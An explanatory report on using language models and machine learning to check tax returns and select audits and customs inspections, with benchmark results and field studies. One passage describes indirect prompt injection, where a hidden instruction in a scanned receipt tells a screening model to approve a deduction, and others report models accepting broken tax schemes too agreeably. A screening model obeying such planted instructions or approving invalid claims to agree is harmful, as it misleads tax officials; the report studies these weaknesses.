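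The researchers asked whether each strategy was "viable" and whether it was "correct". A viable strategy had a reasonable basis in law, which can protect a taxpayer from penalties even if the scheme later fails. A strategy was correct if the law actually produced the result. The models had the legal texts, so they had little need to rely on memory, which sometimes leads them to invent cases. They did not see the expert's analysis for the whole strategies discussed below.

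| What the model accepted | o3 | Claude 4 | Gemini 2.5 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis steps as viable, of 193 | 193 | 193 | 185 | 192 |
| Real strategies as viable, of 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 36 |
| Real strategies as correct, of 36 | 26 | 22 | 31 | 26 |
| Altered strategies as viable, of 36 | 12 | 20 | 14 | 31 |
| Altered strategies as correct, of 36 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

The fourth row is the most informative. The three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, still accepted between a third and more than half of the broken strategies as viable. Llama 3.3, an older kind of model included as a baseline, accepted nearly all of them.

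The zeros in the last row are weak evidence, even though they look much better. At first the models kept accepting altered strategies as correct, often by assuming convenient facts they hadn't been given. The researchers rewrote the altered steps to rule out those assumptions, having decided to stop only when all three reasoning models rejected all 36. The zeros therefore don't measure how often the models would accept a new broken strategy. The numbers for "viable" answers are more trustworthy because the researchers didn't track them while rewriting, though the clearer wording probably improved them too.

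The first row has a similar problem, because the researchers revised the analysis in response to the models' valid objections. The right score for the third row is unknown. Many viable schemes would lose in court, so a model that calls 31 schemes correct may be wrongly accepting more of them than one that calls 22 correct.

The models were also too agreeable in other parts of the study. They graded strategies that earlier models had invented, on a scale from 0 to 3. Claude 4 never gave a 0, and it graded half the strategies higher than the expert did. The rank correlation with the expert's grades was 0.48 for o3 and Gemini 2.5 and 0.30 for Claude 4 (1 would mean perfect agreement on the order). A model that tends to agree would let bad schemes through if an official asked whether they worked. If the official asked whether a return was abusive, the same tendency might produce false accusations,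 but the study didn't test that.

The earlier models had some success at devising tax strategies. When the researchers gave o1-preview only the law, the starting position and the goals, 11 of its 36 strategies worked, and one appears to be new. It uses a common trust fund that holds two investments, one of which gains whatever the other loses. The fund sells the losing investment while the taxpayer has the largest share, so most of the loss goes to the taxpayer. Other investors then put in more money, and the fund sells the gaining investment later in the same tax year, so most of the gain goes to them. A tax agency could use a model this way to find loopholes before advisers do. The researchers have given all 36 strategies to IRS staff but published only five.

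All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. But on real returns, someone would still have to notice that steps scattered across the filings of several partnerships and trusts belong to the same scheme. Shelter Check doesn't test this, because it presents each scheme as a numbered list of steps.

### Letting a program apply the rules

Language models read well but calculate unreliably, so many researchers have a separate program do the calculation. In the usual design, an expert first writes the tax rules in Prolog, a programming language for stating rules and drawing conclusions from them. The language model then turns the taxpayer's story into Prolog facts, such as the taxpayer's pay and wedding date, and the Prolog program works out the tax.

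*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) compared several versions of this design on the 100 SARA cases that ask for an amount. The system gave no answer if the program failed to run or if two attempts that were supposed to agree did not.

| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers directly | 76 | 24 | 0 |
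| GPT-5 answers directly twice, and the answers must agree | 73 | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5 writes both the rules and the facts in Prolog | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| An expert writes the rules, GPT-5 the facts | 86 | 9 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 answers directly and also with the expert's rules, and the answers must agree | 47 | 0 | 53 |

GPT-5 got more cases right and fewer wrong when it was given the expert's rules, along with five similar cases that an expert had already translated. The last method made no mistakes, but it left more than half the cases to a person. It gave only 47 answers, all correct, so its true error rate could still be about 6%.

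The researchers also estimated what the errors would cost a tax adviser who had to pay for them. They counted any tax overpaid, a 20% penalty on large underpayments and $270 for each case the system passed to a professional. GPT-5's direct answers cost about $299 per return, and the version with expert rules cost about $16. The $299 estimate is very uncertain because a few large errors dominate it. A tax authority would need a different formula, because overstated tax would lead to wrongful bills and unanswered cases would take up officials' time.

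A hybrid leaves a record that shows an official or a taxpayer which fact and which rule produced the result. It is also more consistent when the numbers change. In the test by Kordjamshidi and colleagues that lowered GPT-5's direct score from 98% to 73%, the Prolog version stayed at 95%. But on yes-or-no questions without calculation, GPT-5 did better on its own, with 90% against 81%. A program also can't correct the model's misunderstanding. If the model records the $6,000 from Reyes's sister as a sale, Prolog will tax it as a sale. Dou and colleagues found that many of the models' programs ran without errors but gave the wrong answer.

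Writing the rules is expensive. Direct File, the IRS's own filing software, cost $16 million and took more than two years to build, according to Han and colleagues. They tried to have language models write the rules too. Their system splits a tax form into cells, and the model writes a small piece of code for each cell from the IRS instructions. The system runs the code on sample returns with known answers, finds the cells with wrong results and has the model rewrite their code. When all the results match the known answers, the researchers freeze the program and test it on the TaxCalcBench returns, which they did not use to write it.

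GPT-6's program for 2025 got 95% of those returns right at the first attempt and 100% after repairs, compared with 66% for GPT-6 working alone with web search. The comparison is not quite exact. The paper describes 51 test returns, but judging by the percentages, the models working alone were probably tested on about 50 and the programs on about 40. The gap in accuracy is far too large to be explained by this difference.

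Other models were less dependable. Claude Opus 5.5's program reached 85% with this method and 95% with ordinary debugging. GPT-5.5's program for 2024 got only 35% right, mainly because the line that calculates the refund was faulty. Such an error affects everyone owed a refund, but a programmer who finds it can fix it for all of them at once.

A perfect score on the test returns doesn't prove that a program is right, either, because those returns exercised only about 73% of the branches in the code, the alternative paths for different circumstances. Han and colleagues therefore used formal proofs to compare 50 cells from Opus 5.5's program with a reference version. They proved that 43 were equivalent and found inputs that gave different results for the other seven. Six of those differences were Opus's mistakes. In the seventh, the reference was wrong because it used $400,000 for some widowed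 taxpayers instead of the $200,000 in the IRS instructions.

Programmers can find some errors without knowing the correct tax for any return. *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* (Gogani-Khiabani, Dewangan and colleagues, 2025) describes comparing taxpayers who differ in only one respect. For example, a blind person should never owe more tax than an otherwise identical sighted person, because blind people get a larger standard deduction. Such comparisons exposed faults in older versions of OpenTaxSolver, the free tax program that Han and colleagues later used for their sample returns.

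Hybrids can also search for avoidance schemes. In *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) wrote company and tax rules as code and had a program try thousands of ways for a multinational to set up subsidiaries and license a patent between them. A language model translated the user's plain-English facts and rules into code. All the complete plans involved the same business, so large differences in profit pointed to a loophole. The most profitable group relied on two Dutch provisions that multinationals had used in a real scheme, the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich". The test was easy because the program included only about a dozen laws, and the researchers presumably chose them with that scheme in mind.

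### Getting the same answer every time

A tax authority usually has no known correct answer to check a model's result against, whereas someone using AI to prove a theorem can run it a hundred times, check the proofs and keep the one that works. If a model finds a deduction valid on three runs and invalid on the fourth, the authority can't tell which result is right. The model could also treat two electricians with the same receipts differently by chance. Its best performance therefore matters less to the authority than how often it gets every version of an easy question right.

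*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On average, they got all four variants right on all four attempts, 16 answers in all, for 86% of the groups.

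Claude Opus 5.5 was less than seven points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single attempt, but it got all 16 answers right for only 63% of the groups, against 92% for Astra. These aren't the error rates an authority should expect, because the exam has nothing to do with tax and its makers chose questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrongly. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved misreading an image, which is a greater concern for photographed receipts than for electronic records.

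Astra's mistakes cluster on particular questions. If they were independent, its 97.8% accuracy would produce 16 right answers in a row only about 70% of the time, but it did so 92% of the time. Across all 18 models in the study, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

Random and systematic errors would cause different problems for an authority. Suppose a million people claim the same deduction and a model misjudges 2% of the claims. If the errors are random, 20,000 people get a wrong result and have nothing in common that would help officials find them. If the model instead misjudges every claim from one group, such as people who changed jobs in March, the total is still 20,000, and the same people may get a wrong result every year. But once a tester finds one of those cases, the authority can look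 for the rest.

Running the model again helps mainly with random errors. In the Prolog study, requiring two direct answers from GPT-5 to agree cut its mistakes from 24 to 9. Sadowski and Chudziak found that disagreement between three runs exposed only 11% to 35% of the contradictions in their tax cases, far fewer than asking the model to check the facts did. A second company's model may not catch a systematic error either. In one group of Google exam questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, though they rarely failed the other three.

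## What wider screening has found in tax

No tax authority appears to have published results from running an LLM over all its taxpayers' returns, so nobody knows how much unpaid tax one would find. The evidence from real audits comes from older tools, mostly machine-learning models and formulas that score the numbers on a return. The same examiners would have to review the returns an LLM flagged, so the record of those tools is the best available guide to the value of better choosing which returns to audit.

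### What the IRS's models have achieved

The machine-learning model that now sorts candidate Forms 1040 learns from every individual return except those with suspected identity theft. For each line a taxpayer has filled in, it computes an expected amount from patterns across returns and compares it with the reported amount. The bigger the difference, the higher the line's risk score. If returns like the electrician's usually show $6,000 of vehicle costs and hers shows $15,000, her vehicle costs will be near the top of the list. The examiner receives the three riskiest issues and can drop them or add others.

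Employees who sorted the same returns by hand got different results. According to TIGTA, the IRS was able to move 14 of these employees to examinations, and its managers estimate that the extra examinations could produce $26.1 million in additional assessments a year. That is nearly $1.9 million per employee, but only about a thousandth of the $26.8 billion that examiners recommended in fiscal 2025. The estimated gain comes entirely from saved labour, so it would be the same even if the model were no better at spotting errors than the employees it replaced.

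A second machine-learning model adds up the risks on each return to select returns for examination. A pilot suggested it would bring in more tax per hour of examination than existing methods, but also have a higher no-change rate. By May 2025 the IRS had not decided whether to use it.

The two results are compatible. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the old method picks 100 returns and 88 need corrections averaging $5,000, for a total of $440,000. The new method picks 100 others and only 70 need corrections, but these average $9,000, for a total of $630,000. The IRS collects 43% more from the same number of examinations, but it examines 30 people whose returns need no correction, up from 12. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the IRS values those people's time and whether the burden falls unequally, for instance by race.

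The IRS also has machine-learning models for businesses. One, in use since March 2021, looks for unusual lines on the returns of corporations with assets of $10 million to $250 million. Nearly half the examinations chosen by the score it replaced had ended with no change, but the division had no data on the results of examinations chosen by the new model. Another model helped to select 82 partnership returns for tax year 2021, from partnerships with more than $10 billion in assets on average. None of those examinations had closed when TIGTA reported.

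TIGTA concluded that the IRS could not readily show whether its models improved on earlier methods. The agency had tested them before deployment but had no adequate process for checking them afterwards. It agreed to create one if staffing allowed. The problem extends beyond examinations. GAO found that the IRS's AI inventory lacked information on the expected benefits to the agency of more than a quarter of the uses listed.

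All these models are "unsupervised", meaning that they learn what returns normally look like from data that doesn't show which past returns were wrong. This lets the IRS use current data instead of waiting years for audits to finish. However, the models may flag unusual returns that are correct, and miss dishonest ones if most people in the same trade hide a similar share of their cash. TIGTA wanted the IRS to feed examination results back into the models, which would help with the false alarms. Finding dishonest returns that look normal also requires random examinations like those in the National Research Program.

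### Why an algorithm did well in Italy and badly in Senegal

Researchers evaluating a selection method have a similar difficulty, because they can't see what an audit would have found on a return that nobody audited. Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, in *Refining public policies with machine learning*, partly solved this problem using data from Italy, where the tax agency has five years to audit a return. Officials audited some returns in the fourth or fifth year after first passing them over, so the researchers knew what an earlier audit would have found.

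The researchers had data on about 19 million returns from sole proprietors and 257,701 audits. They used a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Theirs had 1,000 trees, each of which sorts returns by a series of questions about features such as turnover, costs and trade. They trained the forest on 161,940 audited returns and tested it on 40,553 from other taxpayers.

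The forest predicted individual cases poorly, explaining only 13% of the variation in the evasion that auditors detected. It predicted averages much better, so it could tell a promising group of returns from an unpromising one. A score like this can improve a program of thousands of audits, but it is very weak evidence against any one trader.

The researchers first found that if the agency dropped the tenth of early audits with the lowest predicted evasion, it would lose only 3.1% of the evasion it detected. When they ranked audits by the money they expected the agency to recover, the bottom 9% brought in less than they cost, and four-fifths of those brought in nothing.

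The researchers then replaced the worst tenth with the most promising of the later audits. Detected evasion rose by 39%, or €175 million a year. A separate exercise aimed to increase the money actually recovered, which rose by 29%, or €28 million. The sums differ so much partly because people who have evaded more are less likely to pay, and because the researchers counted a case as zero unless the taxpayer paid in full and on time. Even replacing the worst tenth with average audits raised detected evasion by 6.5%.

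This is good evidence that the agency was wasting some of its audits, but the 39% comes from a simulation. The replacements were returns that officials did eventually audit, used as stand-ins for good cases that nobody had found yet. Officials audited only about 2% of sole proprietors' returns, and the model might do worse on the other 98%, which we can learn little about from the audits.

In a field trial in Senegal, an algorithm did worse than tax inspectors at choosing which firms to audit. *How to Target Enforcement at Scale* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022), an early paper on the trial, describes the design. Tax offices chose half of their full audits, in which a team visits the firm, and the algorithm chose the other half. For desk audits, which an inspector does from the office, the inspector chose 45% of cases, the algorithm chose 45%, and 10% were drawn at random.

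The algorithm was a fixed formula and used no machine learning. It compared each firm's declarations with customs records, government payments and, in later years, reports from its trading partners. It also looked for figures that were unusual for that kind of firm. The researchers used a formula because they wanted inspectors to understand it and had too few past audit results to train much else.

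The current version of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits the algorithm had chosen. Those audits detected 47% less evasion, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

These figures differ between versions of the paper. The 2022 version put the gap in starting audits at only four points and found no significant difference in the sums that audits required firms to pay. Another version of the abstract, by Bachas and colleagues, gives 18 points and 89%. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than it appears from the latest figures, but the algorithm did not beat the inspectors overall in any version.

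| | Italy | Senegal |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Random forest (machine learning) | Fixed risk formula |
| Test | Simulation using past audits | Field experiment |
| Comparison | Worst tenth of audits against the best replacements | Algorithm's choices against inspectors' choices |
| Data behind the tool | 161,940 audited returns, about 250 variables | Few past audit results; outside records for about 28% of taxpayers |
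| Change in detected evasion | +39% | −47% |

The Italian and Senegalese results conflict less than they seem to, because the algorithms faced different tests. In Italy, the algorithm only had to improve on the audits it rated worst, and the officials' other choices stayed in place. In Senegal, the algorithm had to match the inspectors across about half the program. Even people who choose cases well make some bad choices, so an algorithm could easily improve on those without matching people overall.

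Inspectors in Senegal also had more control over the outcome. They could put less effort into cases assigned by computer, and nothing in their pay or careers discouraged doing so. Some of the undetected evasion may have been in audits they never carried out. The researchers point to the inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data, and estimate that even machine learning would have raised detected evasion only moderately. The inspectors knew things about local firms that no database recorded. They also preferred larger firms, with 50% to 80% more revenue in the 2022 analysis, because the same rate of evasion is worth more money there.

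In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) found that an algorithm valued property for tax in Senegal better than officials did. They attribute the gap to officials' limited knowledge, not to collusion with owners. A house's size and location explain much of its value, but the figures a firm declares may be the ones it has falsified.

For some randomly chosen desk audits in the audit experiment, the researchers gave the inspector a list of the main risks and detailed outside records about the firm, much as an LLM preparing case files would. In the 2022 results, the extra information made inspectors more likely to start the audit but did not significantly increase what they found. A model that wrote a clearer file might do better, but it would have to add something the inspector couldn't already work out.

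### Where the extra tax could come from

In the 2022 results from Senegal, the algorithm was more likely than inspectors to uncover evasion at firms with third-party data, and less likely at firms without it. A Danish experiment, published by Henrik Kleven and colleagues in 2011, helps explain why. They worked with the tax authority, which thoroughly audited a random half of a sample of more than 40,000 people and did not audit the other half.

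The audits found an evasion rate of only about 0.3% on income that employers, banks and others had reported, compared with around 40% on income that people reported themselves. Danes who could hide income often did, but most could hide little because the tax authority already knew what they earned. The audits counted only the evasion that auditors detected, so the true rate for self-reported income was probably higher.

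An LLM that rechecked wages and bank interest would therefore find very little, because ordinary matching already checks them. The gains should be largest where a record exists but nobody has compared it with the return. Daniel Reyes's bank statements would be an example if the IRS could get them. A simpler example is Senegal, where many firms that appeared in customs or payment records had filed no tax declaration for the same year. Finding those firms requires only a list and a reliable identifier, not an LLM. LLMs would help most where the useful facts are in contracts, invoices and correspondence.

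Audits also tend to bring in more per dollar spent when taxpayers have higher incomes. Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2023) estimated what the IRS gets back for each dollar it spends on audits. For tax years 2010 to 2014, the average audit initially brought in $2.17 per dollar. Audits of people between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of income brought in about $3.20, and audits of the top 0.1% about $6.30. Including the extra tax that people pay in later years because of the audit, an additional dollar spent yields more than $12 above the 90th percentile and about $5 below the median.

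Audits of the rich take more hours, but the additional tax more than covers the cost. An LLM could also save the most reading on these audits, since a wealthy person's return may depend on hundreds of pages from partnerships and trusts. Cutting the hours per case would raise more revenue per dollar spent, even if examiners found no more unpaid tax than they do now. It is reasonable to hope for these savings, but they can't be confirmed from these estimates, which come from conventional audits.

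### Too few people to follow up

The IRS had planned to nearly triple its audit rate for corporations with more than $250 million in assets between tax years 2019 and 2026. It also planned to raise the rate for complex partnerships with more than $10 million in assets from 0.1% to 1%. TIGTA considered these plans unlikely to survive the staff cuts. Accounting Today's *IRS AI projects fall by the wayside due to staff cuts* reports that the agency lost more than 25% of its workforce, with especially heavy losses in technology. The research unit told GAO that it had lost 63 employees who worked on AI full-time or part-time.

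A very successful new model would roughly cancel out one year of cuts. Suppose that it raised the tax found per examination by 39%, as in the Italian simulation. The Taxpayer Advocate counted 39% fewer new examinations in fiscal 2025, which would leave the total tax found 15% lower. The inspector general counted 21% fewer, which would leave the total 10% higher.

A model can at least help a shrinking agency decide which audits to drop. If the Italian agency had dropped the 40% of audits that the random forest rated lowest, it would have lost only about 20% of the evasion it detected. The IRS's cuts were much cruder. Its small-business division stopped opening examinations for months.

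Some people expect AI to make up for the missing staff. Tom O'Saben of the National Association of Tax Professionals told reporters that the IRS would use AI alongside its DIF scores so that it could "avoid the personnel, which they don't have". He expects many automated audits that question deductions or propose changes. This could work for simple mismatches like those in the underreporter program, but it is much less likely to work for Reyes's $6,000, where someone has to judge whether to believe his explanation.

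Fewer examinations also mean fewer results to learn from. The Italian model was trained on more than 160,000 past audits, while the researchers in Senegal had too few results to train a comparable one. An LLM can read an invoice without past audits, but the authority needs them to check whether the model's flags are right. The slowest cases are the hardest to learn from. The corporate examinations that the IRS's large-business division closed in fiscal 2023 took more than a year on average, and by then the division had already run its model on newer returns.

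### What audits do to later returns

Most of the revenue from an audit may come after it ends. Boning and colleagues followed the later returns of people who had been audited at random, and estimated that the increase in the tax they paid was worth at least three times what the audit itself had raised. The effect was fairly similar across income groups. If the estimate is right, judging a model that selects returns for audit only by the tax its audits raise directly leaves out most of the revenue.

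The Danish experiment also found more honest reporting after an audit. In the second stage, the authority sent employees letters warning of a coming audit, and the letters increased their self-reported income. Both the audits and the letters had little effect on income that third parties had already reported. We would expect this pattern if people respond to the chance of getting caught.

However, these effects followed real audits or letters threatening them. Announcing that a computer reads every return might scare people into reporting honestly for a year or two. If the tax authority then didn't act on the flags, people would presumably stop worrying about being flagged.

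An audit that finds nothing can also lead a taxpayer to report less income later. Beer, Kasper and colleagues (2020) followed about 7,500 self-employed Americans and found that those whose audit led to more tax reported more income afterwards, while those whose audit led to no change reported about 15% less than they otherwise would have. Some may have learned how much an examiner can miss, and others may have been angry at the trouble. This makes the IRS's pilot look less attractive, because a model that brings in more money per hour but leads to more examinations that change nothing could lose some of that money in later years. In the Italian data, audited taxpayers were also more likely than others to close their business within three years, though the audits may not have caused the closures.

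An authority could consider these later effects when it chooses cases. *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning* (Lacoste and Farooq, 2025) develops a method for Pakistan that estimates the immediate revenue from auditing each taxpayer, the audit's long-run effect on tax, and its cost. The method would favour auditing some people whose returns contain small errors but who would report much more afterwards. The approach makes sense, but the long-run effect on one person is much harder to estimate than the average effect on thousands.

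There is a strong case that audits deter noncompliance, but the case that screening alone does so is weak and depends on how often a flag leads to a letter or examination that turns out to be justified.

### How filers would adapt

Bachas and colleagues cite studies in which firms responded to new third-party records by moving their evasion to items that were harder to verify. In one of them, the Ecuadorian tax authority told firms that it had found revenue missing from their returns. The firms corrected their revenue, but they also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for each additional dollar of revenue, so the government collected very little extra tax. A program that matched only sales would have detected the corrected revenue but missed the higher costs.

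The IRS keeps its DIF formula secret, but anyone can pay for a capable LLM and ask which parts of a return look suspicious. This could help an honest electrician find her mistake about the family car before she files, which could be a real benefit. It could also let a dishonest filer keep changing the numbers until the model flags nothing. Nobody seems to have measured how common either use would be.

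An LLM can also write a plausible invoice in a few seconds, with a consistent date, part number and tax amount. A screening model that checked paperwork only for consistency would tend to pass the best forgeries. The remedy is to compare each document with a record from the other party, as Indian officials do when they check a buyer's claim for a tax credit against the seller's return. That doesn't help if both parties are lying or the supplier is abroad.

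Filers could attack the screening model, for example by hiding an instruction to approve the deduction in a scanned receipt. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) describes a public competition in this kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection. All 13 leading models tested were vulnerable, with success rates of 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt. If attempts were independent, a hundred at the lowest rate would have about a 39% chance of at least one success. A tax authority could treat any hidden instruction as a reason to examine the return, which would make the attack risky for the filer, who has to sign the return.

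### What studies of LLMs and fraud leave out

Research on LLMs and fraud is growing quickly, but most of it concerns bank cards, online shopping and phone scams. Gabani's review covers 49 studies, benchmarks and surveys of LLMs in fraud detection, content moderation and related security work. Of these, 18 deal with fraud and investigation, and most of those report how well a model did on a fixed set of past cases.

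None of them reported the time or dollar cost per decision. None tested calibration either, which means checking whether, for example, about 80% of the cases a model rates as 80% likely to be fraud are fraud. A tax authority would need this to set the threshold for flagging a case. If only 30% of those cases were fraud, officials investigating them would spend most of their time on people who had done nothing wrong.

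Only one of the 18 focused on drift, the tendency of a model to get worse as fraud changes. Most did not test the system against people trying to fool it. Gabani also searched for work on appeals against LLM-assisted decisions in content moderation, and found none that studied how the appeals worked or turned out.

One of the more thorough studies in the review tested LLM agents on 500 credit-card fraud investigations, which is similar to the work of a tax examiner. The agents took about seven steps per case, and the researchers checked whether the agents found relevant evidence and reasoned consistently from it. But the study did not measure calibration or test whether a fraudster could mislead the agents.

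Gabani worked alone and searched harder for some kinds of evidence on content moderation than on fraud, so the review may have missed some studies. Companies also have good reason to keep the details of their fraud systems secret. The main collection stopped in May 2026, and a quick check in July found newer papers that did report calibration or response times, though not for tax.

Gabani concludes that the evidence best supports a mixed design, in which conventional models handle routine decisions and LLMs help with explanations, difficult cases and investigations. The evidence from tax also fits this design. Decision trees need little computing power and are good at finding patterns in the numbers on a return.

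LLMs might also help by building better conventional models. In *SAGE* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026), one LLM agent studies a dataset, a second writes a program to detect fraud in it, and a third repeatedly criticises and edits the program. On five datasets from payments, online commerce and telecommunications, the resulting programs beat the competing methods in 96% of comparisons. The datasets came with labels showing which cases were fraudulent, but a tax authority has such labels only for the returns it has examined.

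## Checking goods and travellers at the border

A few customs services have far more checked cases to learn from than any tax authority. Nigeria's customs service has inspected nearly every consignment entering the country, so its records include faults in declarations that looked ordinary. Researchers have used these records to test how well a model selects what to inspect.

### What a false declaration hides

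For most goods, the duty depends on the tariff code, the value and the country of origin:

duty = value × (ordinary rate for the tariff code + any extra rate for the origin)

An importer can get any of the three wrong, by mistake or on purpose. Kim, Tsai and colleagues (2020), in *DATE*, give the example of a television declared as a computer monitor, which cuts the ordinary duty from 8% to nothing. Suppose an importer brings in 1,000 televisions worth $200 each, and the country charges an extra 20% on any screen made where these were made. (Apart from the 8% and the zero, the figures are invented.)

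| Declaration | Value | Ordinary duty | Extra duty | Total | Duty hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | $200,000 | $16,000 | $40,000 | $56,000 | – |
| Wrong code: "monitors" | $200,000 | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $16,000 |
| Understated value: $120 each | $120,000 | $9,600 | $24,000 | $33,600 | $22,400 |
| False origin | $200,000 | $16,000 | $0 | $16,000 | $40,000 |
| All three | $120,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $56,000 |

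An officer who opens a box can usually tell a television from a monitor. The price is harder to check, because the invoice may understate it and the importer may have paid the rest separately. Origin can be harder still, because someone can change a label, and the legal origin may depend on which factory did the last substantial work. An LLM could help check value and origin by reading contracts, payment records and factory documents, if customs had those documents and they were genuine.

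Some false declarations don't reduce the duty. An importer may use the wrong code to get round a ban, or overstate the value to disguise money sent abroad as payment for goods. A model that checks only for missing duty would miss the overstated value, as well as smuggled goods that appear in no declaration.

### Ranking declarations by risk

DATE is a machine-learning model that ranks import declarations for inspection. It uses import records supplied by a customs service to estimate each consignment's risk of undervaluation and the extra revenue an inspection would bring. Staff from Nigerian customs and the World Customs Organization (WCO) helped develop the model, and the WCO has offered it to members through its data-analysis project, BACUDA.

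The model begins with 100 small decision trees. Each applies up to four tests to a consignment, such as whether it weighs more than 100 kg or contains more than five items. A consignment's path through a tree represents a combination of features, and some combinations are more suspicious than any one feature. A neural network then learns which paths matter for which importers and tariff codes. It produces a fraud score and a revenue estimate, and an officer can see the paths that influenced them most.

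Kim and colleagues trained DATE on Nigerian declarations from 2013 to 2016 and tested it on 276,440 from 2017, of which 2.24% were illicit. The table shows what officers would have found by inspecting the declarations with the highest fraud scores.

| Share inspected | Inspected declarations that were illicit | Share of all illicit declarations found | Share of recoverable revenue found |
|---|---|---|---|
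| 1% | 92.7% | 41.3% | 45.0% |
| 2% | 80.8% | 72.1% | 67.1% |
| 5% | 38.8% | 86.5% | 84.4% |
| 10% | 20.2% | 90.3% | 89.0% |

The first few inspections are by far the most useful. Raising the inspection rate from 5% to 10% would add about 13,800 inspections but catch only about 240 more illicit consignments, fewer than two per hundred extra inspections. That is a lower rate than random selection from all the original consignments would achieve, because the model has already picked out most of the fraud.

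DATE did far better than simple rules. Inspecting the most valuable 1% of consignments would have produced a hit rate of 2.8%, and choosing the importers with the worst records would have produced 11.4%. But ordinary decision trees reached 90.0%, so DATE's neural network added little to the hit rate. It helped more in finding the cases that involved the most revenue, raising the share of revenue found from 24.6% to 45.0%.

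The data have a serious flaw. Because of a technical fault, the researchers couldn't get the values importers had originally declared for the illicit consignments, so they used the values officers had corrected after inspection, which a live system wouldn't have. These consignments appeared to be worth 66% more than typical ones, and the researchers suspected this was partly because of the corrections. When they cut the values by about 40% and reran the test, the hit rate in the top 1% stayed between 92% and 96%. This is reassuring, but real importers don't all understate by similar amounts, so I would expect a live system's hit rate to be lower than 92.7%.

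### Brazil's system explains its suspicions

Brazil has scored all its import declarations since August 2014 with SISAM, the Customs Selection System through Machine Learning. For every product on a declaration, SISAM estimates the probability of about 30 types of error, including false descriptions, wrong codes, wrong origins and missing import licences (Coutinho and Jambeiro Filho, 2018, *Brazil’s new integrated risk management solutions*).

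SISAM also estimates what the correct entry might be and how much duty would then be due. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the right code would add $5,000 of duty and a 5% chance that a different code would add $30,000. The expected gain from an inspection is 0.20 × $5,000 + 0.05 × $30,000 = $2,500, before subtracting the cost of the inspection. A consignment with a small chance of a large error can therefore rank above one with a likely but trivial error.

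SISAM learns about errors from the declarations that officers have inspected. It learns what is normal, such as which products a supplier usually sells, from the uninspected ones. If an importer misdeclared the same product a thousand times and nobody checked, the wrong code would start to look normal. SISAM therefore ignores an importer's own uninspected declarations when it assesses that importer, but still uses other importers'.

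SISAM also produces a written explanation of why a consignment is suspicious, including how it calculated the probabilities. Officers resisted the system at first but changed their minds after they began receiving these explanations. By 2018, they based 30% of their decisions to check a consignment on its suggestions. That figure measures how much officers used the system, not how often it was right.

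Jambeiro Filho, Coutinho and Morgero (2024), in *How Brazil transformed Customs control through artificial intelligence and other technologies*, describe a plan to use LLMs to process product descriptions within SISAM. They expect this to be difficult because they want to keep the system's existing strengths. SISAM can learn from a new declaration without full retraining and can leave out one importer's records on the fly, neither of which is easy with an LLM trained on everyone's declarations together. Explanations could also become less dependable, because SISAM's explanations describe its actual calculation, whereas an LLM can write a convincing reason that had little to do with its answer.

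*O uso da inteligência artificial na fiscalização tributária e a opacidade algorítmica*, by Cunha, Stamile and Grupenmacher, criticises the existing system, using SISAM as its case study of opaque algorithms in tax administration. An explanation shown only to the customs officer doesn't help the importer.

Brazilian customs also offers importers a tool, CLASSIF, which suggests tariff codes from a description alone. Its developers deliberately left out the other information that SISAM uses. A dishonest importer can keep rewording a description until CLASSIF suggests a code with a lower duty, but SISAM may still detect that the supplier has never sold such a product. Jambeiro Filho and colleagues tried CLASSIF on ten difficult goods. It gave the correct eight-digit code for six, included the correct four-digit code in a list of alternatives for three, and failed on one.

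### Why some inspections should be random

Customs models need some random inspections for the same reason that the IRS's DIF score needs random audits. Dishonest importers can switch to goods the model doesn't flag, and honest trade changes too. When the DATE team began piloting its model in a live environment, it found that changes in trade could ruin the model's performance.

In *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020) simulated several years of inspections using real records from three African countries. All three had inspected nearly everything, and between 1.6% and 8.2% of their declarations were illicit. The simulated inspection rate started at 100% and fell to 10% within weeks. After that, the model learned only from the consignments it had chosen for inspection. In a second version, the model chose 90% of the inspections and the rest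 were random.

Each percentage below is the extra duty recovered as a share of what a perfect selector would have recovered from the same number of inspections, averaged over the last 13 weeks.

| Country | All inspections random | All chosen by DATE | 90% DATE, 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 7.9% | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| N | 10.0% | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| T | 11.1% | 15.6% | 56.7% |

In country T, where trade had shifted sharply, DATE on its own ended up only slightly better than chance. From 2017, for example, a new country was the main source of one group of clothing. A few random inspections kept the model up to date with such changes. In the other two countries, these inspections made little difference, but they did not worsen results overall.

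The researchers also tried more complex ways of exploring, such as choosing varied consignments that the model was unsure about. In country T, these raised the result from 56.7% to at most 57.7%. Random choice is nearly as good, much simpler, and harder for a dishonest importer to predict.

*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) proposes a compromise for claims investigators. They would usually investigate the claims with the highest predicted risk, but not always, and every other claim would have a small chance of selection. If customs did this and recorded the chances, it could also estimate how many faults it was missing:

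estimated faults = Σ yᵢ/pᵢ

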